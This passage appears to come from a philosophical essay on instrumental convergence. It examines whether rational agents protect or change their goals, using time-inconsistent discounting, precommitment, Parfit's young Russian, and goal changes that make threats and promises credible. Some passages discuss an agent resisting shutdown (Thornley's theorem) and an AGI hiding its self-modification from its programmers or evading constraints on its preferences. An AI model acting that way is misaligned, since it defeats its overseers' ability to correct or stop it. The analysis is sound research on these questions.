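The dispute about timing stems from a dispute about how an agent should evaluate its future. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. If we judge Monday's decision by the goal she had on Monday, dropping the goal led her to refuse cake once, whereas keeping it would have led to no refusals. Southan and colleagues count no failures whether she drops the goal or keeps it, because eating cake was no longer her goal when she refused it.

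Critics trace the disagreement to two ways of evaluating the future. An agent can score every moment by its current values, like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, or score each moment by the values it will have then, like their hedonistic agents.

Suppose that, by Marian's present values, a blue wall at the end of the second day is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. If she doesn't press the button, she will wake up wanting only to sit in the garden. She will certainly manage to do that, and it will be worth 1 by her new values.

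| How Marian evaluates the two days | Press | Don't press | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days by her present values | 1 | 0 | Presses |
| Each day by the values she will have then | 1 | 1 | Either |
| The first day only | 0 | 0 | Either |

The last row gives another diagnosis, that the timing argument describes an agent too short-sighted to care whether its goals change. An agent doesn't need much foresight to start protecting its goals. Suppose a paperclip maker can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips immediately, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. If it looks only one step ahead, it will be indifferent between them. If it looks two steps ahead and could make another ten paperclips at the second step, it will compare 20 paperclips with 10 and keep its goal.

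The tie in the second row is unstable because it depends on the garden being worth exactly as much to the later Marian as the wall would have been. If rain might spoil the painting, so that pressing was worth 0.8, she would prefer to lose her goal. Like the hedonistic chess program, she would be drawn to easier goals. Southan and colleagues make a much weaker claim, that dropping a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied that the agent still has. They don't say that an agent should look for easier goals, or that dropping a goal satisfies anything.

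The comparison therefore doesn't refute Southan and colleagues, who can agree that a realistic agent will press the button and still deny that rationality requires anyone to be a realistic agent. Whether rationality does require this depends on what "instrumentally rational" means. In Omohundro's sense, a rational agent maximizes expected utility by its present utility function, so a Marian who compares 1 with 0 and picks 0 is irrational by definition. The philosophers' requirement is much weaker, since it involves taking the necessary means to one's ends but not adding up future outcomes. Southan and colleagues' position is easier to defend under this weaker requirement, though the delay objection is still a problem for it.

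Work in decision theory generally uses the richer notion. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers agents whose intrinsic desires are picked at random and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured. A bias is weaker than a requirement because it only makes some choices more likely across the range of possible desires. An agent's particular desires or circumstances can still favour a change.

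A theorem about a related problem shows how much such results can assume. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines Elliott Thornley's work on an agent that can affect how likely someone is to press a button that switches it off. Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that if the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. Two of the assumptions are that preferences are transitive and that the agent plans by backward induction, which means it predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to decide what to do now. Marian could plan this way by predicting that without the button she will sit in the garden tomorrow, so the wall will stay half blue. Thorstad notes that some theorists reject backward induction and others reject transitivity, though he doesn't challenge either himself. An agent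 that merely intends the necessary means to its ends need not satisfy all six assumptions.

Thorstad cites the timing paper in a footnote, among several works that challenge the argument from instrumental convergence, but doesn't discuss it. His own objection doesn't dispute the standard of rationality. An agent may have many final goals, and something that advances one may set back another. He applies this to survival, arguing that an agent that values human preferences as well as its other projects might do better overall, judged by its own values, if it let people switch it off. The same reasoning applies to goal protection, because even if keeping a goal serves that goal, we can't tell whether it serves everything the agent values without knowing what else the agent values and how much.

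### A permission and a reason

Even if Southan and colleagues were right about Marian, it wouldn't follow that rational agents will often drop their goals. The law permits people to give away all their savings, but hardly anyone does. To expect an agent to drop a goal, we need a reason to think it would be motivated to, and a paperclip maker that wants only paperclips has no obvious motive. Bostrom was predicting what intelligent agents are likely to do, and his prediction could still be right even if rationality permits them to do something else.

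The prediction does need some connection between having a goal and acting on it. Way discusses the suggestion that being disposed to intend the means is part of intending an end. He agrees with another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, that this can't explain why people ought to take the means in every case, because there can be good reason to have a disposition without good reason to exercise it every time. But a disposition is enough for a prediction. If wanting the wall blue involves a tendency to do what it takes to make it blue, we should expect Marian to press the button, whether or not rationality obliges her to.

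In the exceptions listed by Omohundro and Bostrom, an agent's present goal gives it a positive reason to acquire a different one, not merely permission. Suppose Marian has a contrary neighbour who will paint the whole wall blue overnight, but only if she has stopped wanting it blue. If she keeps her goal, she has an 80% chance of finishing before it rains. If she lets the goal lapse, the wall will certainly be blue, so by her present values she should let it lapse. The delay objection rests on the principle that she should choose now by the goal she has now. That principle supports keeping the goal in the original story and losing it in this one. The timing argument permits either choice in both stories, so it doesn't distinguish the exceptions from other cases.

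Her reason for losing the goal comes entirely from the effects of wanting a blue wall, not from whether a blue wall is worth having. Philosophers call such reasons "state-given" because they depend on the benefits of being in a state of mind, not on the merits of its object. Way illustrates this with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which someone can win a million dollars for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin. Some philosophers deny that the prize is a reason to intend to drink it. They accept only that it is a reason to want the intention and to try to cause oneself to have it. That may be little help to a person, since few of us can form an intention just because someone will pay us for it. But an agent that can rewrite its own goals needs only a reason to cause the change.

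## Agents whose preferences shift with time

An agent that expects its later self to rank the same options differently can have a reason to change its goals, even if nobody else exists to read them, reward them or threaten it. Economists studied this problem in people long before anyone applied it to machines. It usually comes from how an agent discounts the future, which means giving something less weight because it will arrive later.

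### Three ways to discount

Let D(t) be the weight an agent gives now to a unit of utility that will arrive t periods from now, with D(0) = 1. To score a plan, the agent multiplies each period's utility by its weight and adds up the results. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026) traces the three best-known forms of D to Paul Samuelson (exponential, 1937), George Ainslie (hyperbolic, 1975) and David Laibson (quasi-hyperbolic, 1997).

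| Form | Formula | Weights at delays 0, 1, 2, 3 | Each weight divided by the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with δ = 0.9 | D(t) = δᵗ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic, with k = 1 | D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 | D(0) = 1, then D(t) = βδᵗ | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1 |

An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra day of waiting. A hyperbolic discounter is very impatient about the next day and less so about later days. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the hyperbolic discount rate as k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay t grows. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter applies a one-time factor β to any delayed reward, in addition to a constant discount rate.

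Many people behave more like the second or third kind. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite experiments in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next. They have learned nothing new about the money, so their preferences are time-inconsistent.

### Which agents keep to their plans

To see why an exponential discounter never reverses its choice in this way, suppose an agent compares a reward X after a delay of s with a reward Y that comes g periods later. It prefers to wait if D(s + g) × Y is greater than D(s) × X, so its choice depends on the ratio D(s + g)/D(s). As the rewards get closer, s shrinks to 0 but the gap g stays the same. The agent will stick to its choice for every possible X and Y only if the ratio never changes. When s is 0 the ratio is D(g), so the agent needs

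D(s + g) = D(s) × D(g)

*On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) points out that exponential discounting is time-consistent and hyperbolic discounting is not. Exponential discounting is the only form that is time-consistent. If D(1), the discount factor for a delay of one period, is δ, then time consistency requires D(2) to be δ × δ, D(3) to be δ × δ × δ, and so on.

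The economist Robert Strotz had proved this for continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He stressed that the result applies only when the discount depends on delay. A man might look forward to drinking champagne next September 26 because of how far away the day is, or because it is his birthday. If only the date matters, the weight he gives it won't change as the day approaches, so it can't make him change his plans.

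Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose weights change with age in any way at all. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent will keep to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each age k, there is a number α with

d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for all dates t still to come

For an agent to keep to its plans, the weights it gives to different days must, at each age, be a rescaled copy of the ones it started with. Rescaling multiplies every option's value by the same number, so it can't change their ranking. An agent that cares equally about every day until a fixed date, and not at all about later days, therefore keeps to its plans even though it isn't an exponential discounter. An agent that always cares about the next thirty days may not keep to its plans, because its horizon moves.

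The paperclip maker from the earlier examples counts the clips it has made by the end of the year, so it doesn't disagree with its later self about what to do. The realistic agents in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues discount exponentially, weighting later steps by powers of γ, so they can't disagree with their later selves either.

It is unclear how common this problem would be among artificial agents. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper argues that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument is weak, since we can infer little from the number of possible time-inconsistent functions about how likely a real process is to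 produce one. A goal might also refer to dates, or not discount at all. The paper's more convincing argument is that an AGI might copy its preferences from people, whose preferences are often inconsistent. The paper also notes that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount *money* exponentially, because it can always exchange one day's money for another's.

### A reversal and its price

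The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. It knows at time 0 that at time 1 it can either take 10 units of utility immediately or wait until time 2 for 15.

| When the agent judges | 10 units at time 1 | 15 units at time 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Wait |
| Time 1 | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Take the 10 |

If the agent does nothing, it will take the 10 units, which it values at 5 at time 0. If it could make its later self weight times 1 and 2 equally, it would get the outcome it values at 7.5. The change therefore passes the current-goal test if making it loses less than 2.5 units of utility, as valued at time 0. The agent can't get the same result by keeping its weights and waiting, because its later self won't want to wait.

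The agent wants to become patient tomorrow, not now. Offered 10 units now or 15 at time 1, it would compare 10 with 7.5, take the 10, and object to any change to its preferences that stopped it. Strotz saw the same pattern in people who resolve to give up smoking after the weekend. He also mentioned that the United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. He thought this attracted men who wanted the security of army life but didn't want to start it immediately.

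A trader could exploit the reversal. Suppose the agent owns a right to the 10 units, and the trader offers to exchange it for the 15 for a fee of 2 units at time 0. The agent accepts because it values the exchange at 2.5. At time 1 the trader offers to swap back for another 2, and the agent accepts again because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than 7.5. The agent now has what it started with, less 4 units in fees. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* counts vulnerability to "Dutch books", sets of deals that guarantee a loss, among the problems of changing tastes.

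Miller and Yampolskiy deny that this agent is irrational in the economists' sense, because at each moment its preferences are complete and transitive and it does what it most prefers. They compare its disagreement with its later self to one between two people, which doesn't show that either is irrational. The agent's behaviour looks like the fault in Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles, which Omohundro would expect a self-modifying system to repair. But the traveller's preferences conflict at a single moment, whereas this agent loses only because it trades at two different times.

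### Naive and sophisticated agents

How the agent responds to the reversal depends on whether the agent foresees it. Strotz uses the term "spendthrift" for someone who repeatedly makes the best plan for the future and then abandons it, without realizing that he will. Economists now call such a person naive, and call someone who predicts his own reversals sophisticated.

Naivety can leave an agent with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can stop and collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows if it waits. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. At the first step, the agent decides to wait for 2/3. At the second, it decides to wait for 3/4. It makes the same choice at every later step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait twice and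 collect 3/4, because at the start it would value these three rewards at 0.5, 0.6 and about 0.61, and all later ones at less than the third.

According to Strotz, a rational person who sees the problem will either *precommit* or plan *consistently*. Precommitting means removing his later options or attaching a penalty to them. Planning consistently means rejecting any plan he won't carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player. In one of their examples, the agent at step 1 weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it will weight the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

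| Course of action | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value judged at step 1 | Value judged at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice left |
| Continue, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects the outcome worth 9, but its later self takes the early reward and it ends up with 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this, stops at once and gets 8. If it could change its later weights, it could continue and get 9, a gain of 1. The naive agent would gain 4 from the same change, but it doesn't know it has a problem, so it wouldn't give up anything to fix it.

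So an agent's incentive to change its preferences depends partly on how well it can plan around them and partly on how much they shift. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from inconsistency, judged by the agent's first set of weights, can't be much greater than the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive steps. An exponential discounter whose weights vary slightly because of rounding errors therefore has little to gain by rewriting them.

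### Rewriting the discount function

Strotz assumes that people can control their later behaviour but can't simply choose their later tastes. Miller and Yampolskiy ask what an agent would do if it could. Their agent is a hyperbolic discounter that gives utility t periods from now a weight of 1/(1 + t). They propose that it replace this with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. The two formulas agree on the day of the change, when m is 0. After that, a date keeps the weight it had on that day, because t falls by one whenever m rises by one. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the agent is now time-consistent.

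In their example, the agent knows on Monday that on Tuesday it can choose between $16 that day and $30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. If it keeps the old formula, on Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, and take the $16. If it adopts the new formula on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, the values are still 8 and 10, and it waits.

The new formula makes the agent more and more patient. After 99 days, it gives tomorrow 100/101 of today's weight instead of half. The result also depends on which day the agent makes the change, so two copies of the same program that rewrite themselves on different days will have permanently different goals. Suppose the agent will have to choose between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11. If it fixes its weights on day 0, day 11 gets 11/12 of the weight of day 10, so it compares 10 with 13.75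 and waits. If it fixes them on day 10, day 11 gets half the weight of day 10, so it compares 10 with 7.5 and doesn't wait.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make the change, at least not immediately. Its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, or the function may penalize modification. The AGI might want to hide from its programmers that it can rewrite itself. In an expanding universe, even a few nanoseconds spent on the change could put some resources permanently out of reach. The AGI might also have a way to control its later self that uses fewer resources.

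### Binding the action

The standard example of precommitment is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. He still wanted to go to the Sirens when he heard them, but he couldn't. Similarly, the agent choosing between 10 and 15 units could lock up the 10 until time 2, or arrange a penalty of more than 2.5 for taking them.

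Sometimes an agent can stick to its plan just by making its later self decide early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who always plans to save for retirement but prefers to spend the money when the time comes. She joins a scheme that starts in a month, deducts money from her pay automatically and requires a month's notice to leave. The notice period helps because she has to compare spending and saving while both are still in the future. If our quasi-hyperbolic agent had to choose between 10 and 15 units one period in advance, it would choose 15 without needing a penalty.

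Strotz thinks the puzzle is why people don't precommit more often. His answer is that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay to keep their options open. This is a good reason to prefer a change of preference, because it leaves the options open. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the 15 units will shrink to 4, and the agent will find out at time 1 before it chooses. By the weights it has at time 0, its prospects are:

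| What the agent arranges at time 0 | What it does at time 1 | Expected value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes 10 either way | 5 |
| A lock that forces it to wait | Waits either way | 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4 |
| Equal weights for times 1 and 2 | Waits for 15, but takes 10 rather than wait for 4 | 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 7 |

A lock that opened if the reward shrank would work just as well, but the agent would have to anticipate and describe that possibility, which gets harder as the number of possibilities grows. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might bind its later self by making it less intelligent or cutting off some of its information. The later self might then follow the earlier self's instructions, knowing that the earlier self made better decisions. But they admit that this fails if the earlier self can't say what to do in every likely situation, and that a less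 intelligent self may make bad decisions.

### Sticking to a plan

Some philosophers think that a rational agent often needs neither to bind itself nor to change its preferences. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen uses Strotz's work to distinguish myopic from sophisticated choosers. He adds a third kind, the *resolute* chooser, who adopts a plan and carries it out even though another action would better suit the chooser's preferences at the time. A resolute Odysseus would stay on course without being tied up. A resolute agent with β = 0.5 would decide at time 0 to wait for the 15 units, and would then wait without using any resources to bind itself.

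As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McClennen and David Gauthier hold that to be rational is to deliberate in the way that best serves one's concerns, which isn't always the same as choosing the action that best serves them at each moment. On their view, the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle should intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, even though the money is already in the bank. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Far more agree that it is rational to resist some temptations, but that doesn't settle whether resoluteness is the explanation. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that someone who keeps browsing the web while writing a memo needs only to stop in good time, whether or not he planned when to stop. Their account fits a long series of small temptations better than a single choice between 10 and 15.

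The agents in Omohundro's model can't make resolute choices. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility by its present weights, and at time 1 that is taking the 10 units. Remembering that it planned to wait doesn't raise the value of waiting above 7.5. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* describes McClennen's notion of commitment as psychologically complex, and an agent that simply maximizes doesn't automatically have that psychology. It could rewrite itself to follow its plans, which would change its reasoning but not its utility function. But an observer might not be able to tell that change from a change of goal, since the agent would wait in either case.

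Michael Bratman, another defender of planning, originally held that an agent should sometimes stick to a plan against its current preferences, partly because it would regret giving in. In later work he suggests that there may be "rational pressure" to change those preferences instead.

Strotz similarly distinguishes two results of a strict upbringing. Some people learn to behave as if they discounted at a constant rate but keep their original impatience, which shows in occasional binges and extravagances. For others, the training changes their tastes, and precommitment no longer appeals to them.

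An agent therefore needs to change its preferences only when it has no other adequate remedy. This is the case when it can't make itself follow a plan it would rather abandon, and either no lock or penalty will hold its later self or the situation is too unpredictable for it to specify the right action in advance. Many people are sometimes in this position, but few can rewrite their tastes. An artificial agent might be able to rewrite its preferences, though it could also have more reliable ways to bind its later self.

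### Whether this is really an exception

Suppose one line of the hyperbolic agent's code makes it maximize utility weighted by 1/(1 + delay from now). The line never changes, but because it refers to "now", the agent's preferences depend on when it runs the line. On Monday it prefers 30 dollars on Wednesday to 16 dollars on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it prefers the 16 dollars. If that line is the agent's goal, Miller and Yampolskiy's rewrite changes the goal, and the agent had a good reason to change it.

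But the goal might instead be Monday's ranking of what happens on particular dates. In that case, the agent will lose its goal by Tuesday unless it rewrites the line. This resembles Bostrom's point that an agent may have to rewrite its goal in new terms to keep the same content.

The second reading fits the argument for goal protection better. On Monday the agent values the 30 dollars more, and leaving the line alone would make it less likely to get them. Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that an agent can't simply accept its later ranking, because an agent that preferred that ranking would already have it. So the agent always has the usual reason to protect its current ranking.

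Goal-content integrity fails for this agent over time. Unless it rewrites itself, it tries to protect one ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday, so no single ranking is protected all week. The agent also wouldn't resist every change to its utility function. If an engineer offered on Monday to install the new formula, it would accept and might even pay.

If the rewrite succeeds, this can happen only once. The new weights are attached to fixed dates, so the agent's later selves agree with them and have no similar reason to rewrite them. From then on, the agent protects its goal like any other agent. A capable agent that could freely change its own code would probably have made the change early, unless it had one of the reasons for delay that Miller and Yampolskiy describe.

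### Parfit's young Russian

People can also foresee changes in their values that have nothing to do with discounting. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

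The Russian is protecting his goal in the ordinary way. A pill that preserved his socialism would keep his final goals as they are, so he would have every reason to take it. The hyperbolic agent has to rewrite its formula to keep its ranking, while the Russian only has to prevent a change or make sure that it has no effect, and he does the latter. His case is evidence for Bostrom's argument rather than an exception to it, although he deals with his later self much as Odysseus does.

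Parfit thinks an important difference between Odysseus and the middle-aged Russian is that the Russian is of sound mind. The Sirens cloud Odysseus's judgment, as a craving clouds a smoker's, so the crew can reasonably ignore what he says while he hears them. But someone of sound mind can normally release another person from a promise made to him. If the Russian's wife thinks she is still bound, it must be because the man she made the promise to is in some sense no longer there.

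This makes sense on what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity, including connections of memory, character and intention between different times. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so we may describe a life as a series of successive selves, much as we divide a nation's history into periods. The wife may then believe that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that his later self can't release her. Parfit says only that the Complex View makes this belief more plausible.

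Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this unfairly favours the earlier self. Parfit relies on the idea that only the self who received a promise can waive it. But he also thinks it plausible that one self can't bind another by a promise, and the young man is giving away land that his later self will inherit. Beck adds that the husband doesn't lose all his memories, projects and character traits when he stops being a socialist. If enough of the young man survives for the wife to owe him something, enough may survive for him to release her. And after twenty years the wife may be a later self too, no longer fully bound by her promise.

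### The later self's reasons to undo the change

Beck's objection concerns what the young man is entitled to do, but entitlement is not part of the current-goal test. An agent that gives no weight to its later self's rights will override them if that serves its present goal. But its later self can apply the same test. At time 1, the agent with β = 0.5 values the 10 units at 10 and the 15 at 7.5, so it would give up as much as 2.5 units to break any lock its earlier self set up. The middle-aged Russian's own values likewise give him good reason to look for a flaw in the document.

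A successful change of preference removes this motive. If the agent at time 1 gives both dates equal weight, it compares 15 with 10 and does not want to return to its old weights. By the current-goal test, it should now defend its new weights. But the change must take effect before the disputed choice. If Monday's self scheduled the rewrite for Wednesday, Tuesday's self would take the 16 dollars and could cancel the rewrite.

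An AGI might be able to evade an incomplete change to its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy's formula depends on the time since the rewrite, but under relativity, less time passes for a traveller who moves close to the speed of light or spends time near a black hole. They suggest that an AGI only partly bound by its earlier wishes might travel this way, or avoid doing so, to alter how much time had passed for it. A copy it had sent to another solar system might also return with different preferences about time.

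The discount function doesn't show which self's preferences should prevail. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own view of how to divide the income. He doubts that it makes sense to ask what "the individual" wants. As a practical matter, he tentatively suggests trusting the decisions a person makes a couple of years in advance about how much to save and spend, because they don't involve any immediate temptation. That would favour the self who plans over the self who has to carry out the plan. But the planner isn't neutral either, since he leaves his own spending this year untouched.

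## Changing goals to make promises and threats believable

An agent may also want a different goal because having it would change how others treat the agent. People deciding whether to attack, trust or bargain with an agent try to predict what it will do later, and they ignore promises and threats that it will have no reason to carry out. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe. An agent that can't make one with its present goals may be able to make one by changing them.

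### Why people ignore costly threats

The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory of commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them if the trespasser stayed. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much rather not. The trespasser knows this, so he may stay.

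A small game shows the problem. An attacker decides whether to attack, and a defender then decides whether to punish the attack.

| What happens | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without punishment | 4 | −5 |
| Attack with punishment | −6 | −8 |

Suppose the defender announces that it will punish any attack. Once an attack has happened, punishing it would lower the defender's payoff from −5 to −8 and repair nothing, so the defender would choose not to punish. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so it attacks and gains 4. Threatening a punishment a hundred times worse would not help, because the defender would still have no reason to carry it out.

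According to Schelling, a threatener in this position can bluff about how much carrying out the punishment would harm him, or pretend to have underestimated that harm. He can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care about the harm to himself, but Schelling thinks this option "is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". Omohundro proposes that an artificial agent could make itself truly revengeful.

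### Adding a desire for revenge

Suppose the defender adds Omohundro's revenge term to its utility function, with value v whenever it punishes an attack. After an attack, the defender now gets −8 + v if it punishes and −5 if it doesn't, so it punishes if v is more than 3. An attacker that knows this expects to get −6 if it attacks, so it stays away. The defender then gets 0 instead of −5 by its original utility function U, so the change passes the current-goal test.

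The term can also be too large. If v is 9, the defender scores −8 + 9 = 1 when it suffers an attack and takes revenge, which is better than the 0 it gets from peace, so it has a reason to provoke attacks. To avoid this, v must be less than 8. A penalty of more than 3 for leaving an attack unpunished is safer, because it makes the defender retaliate without letting it gain from an attack. Schelling describes commitment in a similar way, as a penalty that someone attaches to every action except the one he is committed to.

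In practice the attacker may be unsure whether the term is there. If it believes with probability q that it is, its expected gain from attacking is

(1 − q) × 4 − q × 6 = 4 − 10q

This is negative when q is above 0.4, so the attacker doesn't even need to think the term is more likely than not.

Deterrence can also fail by accident or because the attacker is reckless. If an attack still comes with probability r, a defender with the term has an expected payoff of −8r. Without the term, an attack is certain and the defender gets −5, so the term is worth having only if r is below 5/8 (62.5%). The requirement is stricter if an attack was unlikely to begin with. If the chance of attack without the term is only 20%, the defender's expected payoff is −1, and the term must bring the chance below 12.5% to be worth having.

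The term must also change what the attacker believes. If the attacker would fall for a bluff, the defender can bluff and keep its goals. If nothing would convince the attacker, the term only adds the losses from revenge to the losses from the attack. Suppose one defender in five has the term, and the attacker can test for it with 90% accuracy, whether the term is present or absent. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result raises q from 0.2 to 0.69, and the attacker stays away. A negative result lowers q to about 0.03, and the attacker attacks. If the test is only 60% accurate, even a positive result leaves q below 0.4, so the attacker always attacks.

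| Accuracy of the test | q after a positive result | Defender with the term expects | Defender without it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.1 × −8 = −0.8 | 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 |
| 60% | 0.27 | −8 | −5 |

By changing its goal, the defender gains 3.7 with the better test and loses 3 with the worse one. Omohundro acknowledges in his 2008 paper that the opponent must believe what the agent reveals about its utility function, and that this complicates matters.

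### Bargaining and the race to commit

Changing what one values can also help in ordinary bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. The easiest way to convince someone that a claim is true is to make it true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would be no better off than if he had paid $20,000. Schelling suggests that he instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

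An agent that could rewrite its utility function could make itself value the house at $16,000. It would then consider the house barely worth buying, but would have saved $4,000 by its old standard. The seller could also pay the third party to release the agent from the bet, but nobody could release it from its new values, and it wouldn't want to be released.

The seller may be able to do the same. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to name a price with these words wins, but if both have already done so by letter, there is no sale. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing.

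The attacker in the deterrence game could also give itself a love of attacking that outweighs any punishment. If it does so first and the defender can see this, a revenge term would only lower the defender's result from −5 to −8, so the defender won't adopt one. If the defender adopts the term first, the attacker has no reason to change its own goal, because it would get −6 instead of 0. If each changes its goal before learning what the other has done, the attacker gets −6 and the defender gets −8. Being able to change goals doesn't guarantee either side an advantage, and it can leave both worse off than if neither could.

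### Promises

A promise can fail for the same reason as a threat. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts Hume's example of two farmers. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will have nothing to gain by returning the favour. The neighbour sees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

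Suppose help is worth 10 to the farmer who receives it and takes 4 from the one who gives it. Each gains 6 if both help and 0 if neither does. Bostrom suggests a final goal of honouring one's earlier commitments. The first farmer could secure the 6 by adopting this goal and letting his neighbour verify it. If he now counts breaking his word as a loss of more than 4, he will return the help.

An agent never has to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to keep a promise that works. The farmer gives up 4 each time, and his change of goal still benefits him because he receives 10 first. So when an agent applies the current-goal test, it should count the full loss from keeping its promises but only a fraction of the loss from carrying out its threats.

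The power to make promises can be valuable even when it looks like a burden. Schelling points out that the legal privileges of a corporation include the "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to it. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to something shameful or commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence. The prisoner wouldn't need to do this if he could lose all interest in informing the police and the kidnapper could see that he had.

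An agent has to choose carefully which commitments to value, because a goal of complete honesty can backfire. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it will only raid the fields. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest agent loses 5 on average, while an agent that everyone knows might lie loses 2.

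### Dispositions that others can partly read

The farmer's change of goal helps only if his neighbour can tell that he has made it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. He contrasts a straightforward maximizer, who always does whatever benefits him most, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people he takes to be constrained too, even when cheating them would benefit him more. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarizes the argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with others who have it.

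Whether this is true depends on how well people read each other. Suppose farmers meet in pairs and decide at the same time whether to help. If both help, each gets 6. If one helps and the other cheats, the helper loses 4 and the cheat gets 10. When two constrained farmers meet, they recognize each other with some probability and both help; otherwise neither does. A constrained farmer also sometimes mistakes a cheat for another constrained farmer and helps him.

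| Share of farmers who are constrained | They recognize each other | They mistake a cheat | Constrained farmer's average | Cheat's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | −0.24 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the constrained farmer meets his own kind half the time and gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.4, but loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4 to cheats. In the last row, he judges people just as well but meets too few others like himself. An agent considering such a change therefore needs to know what kinds of agents it will meet, as well as how transparent it is.

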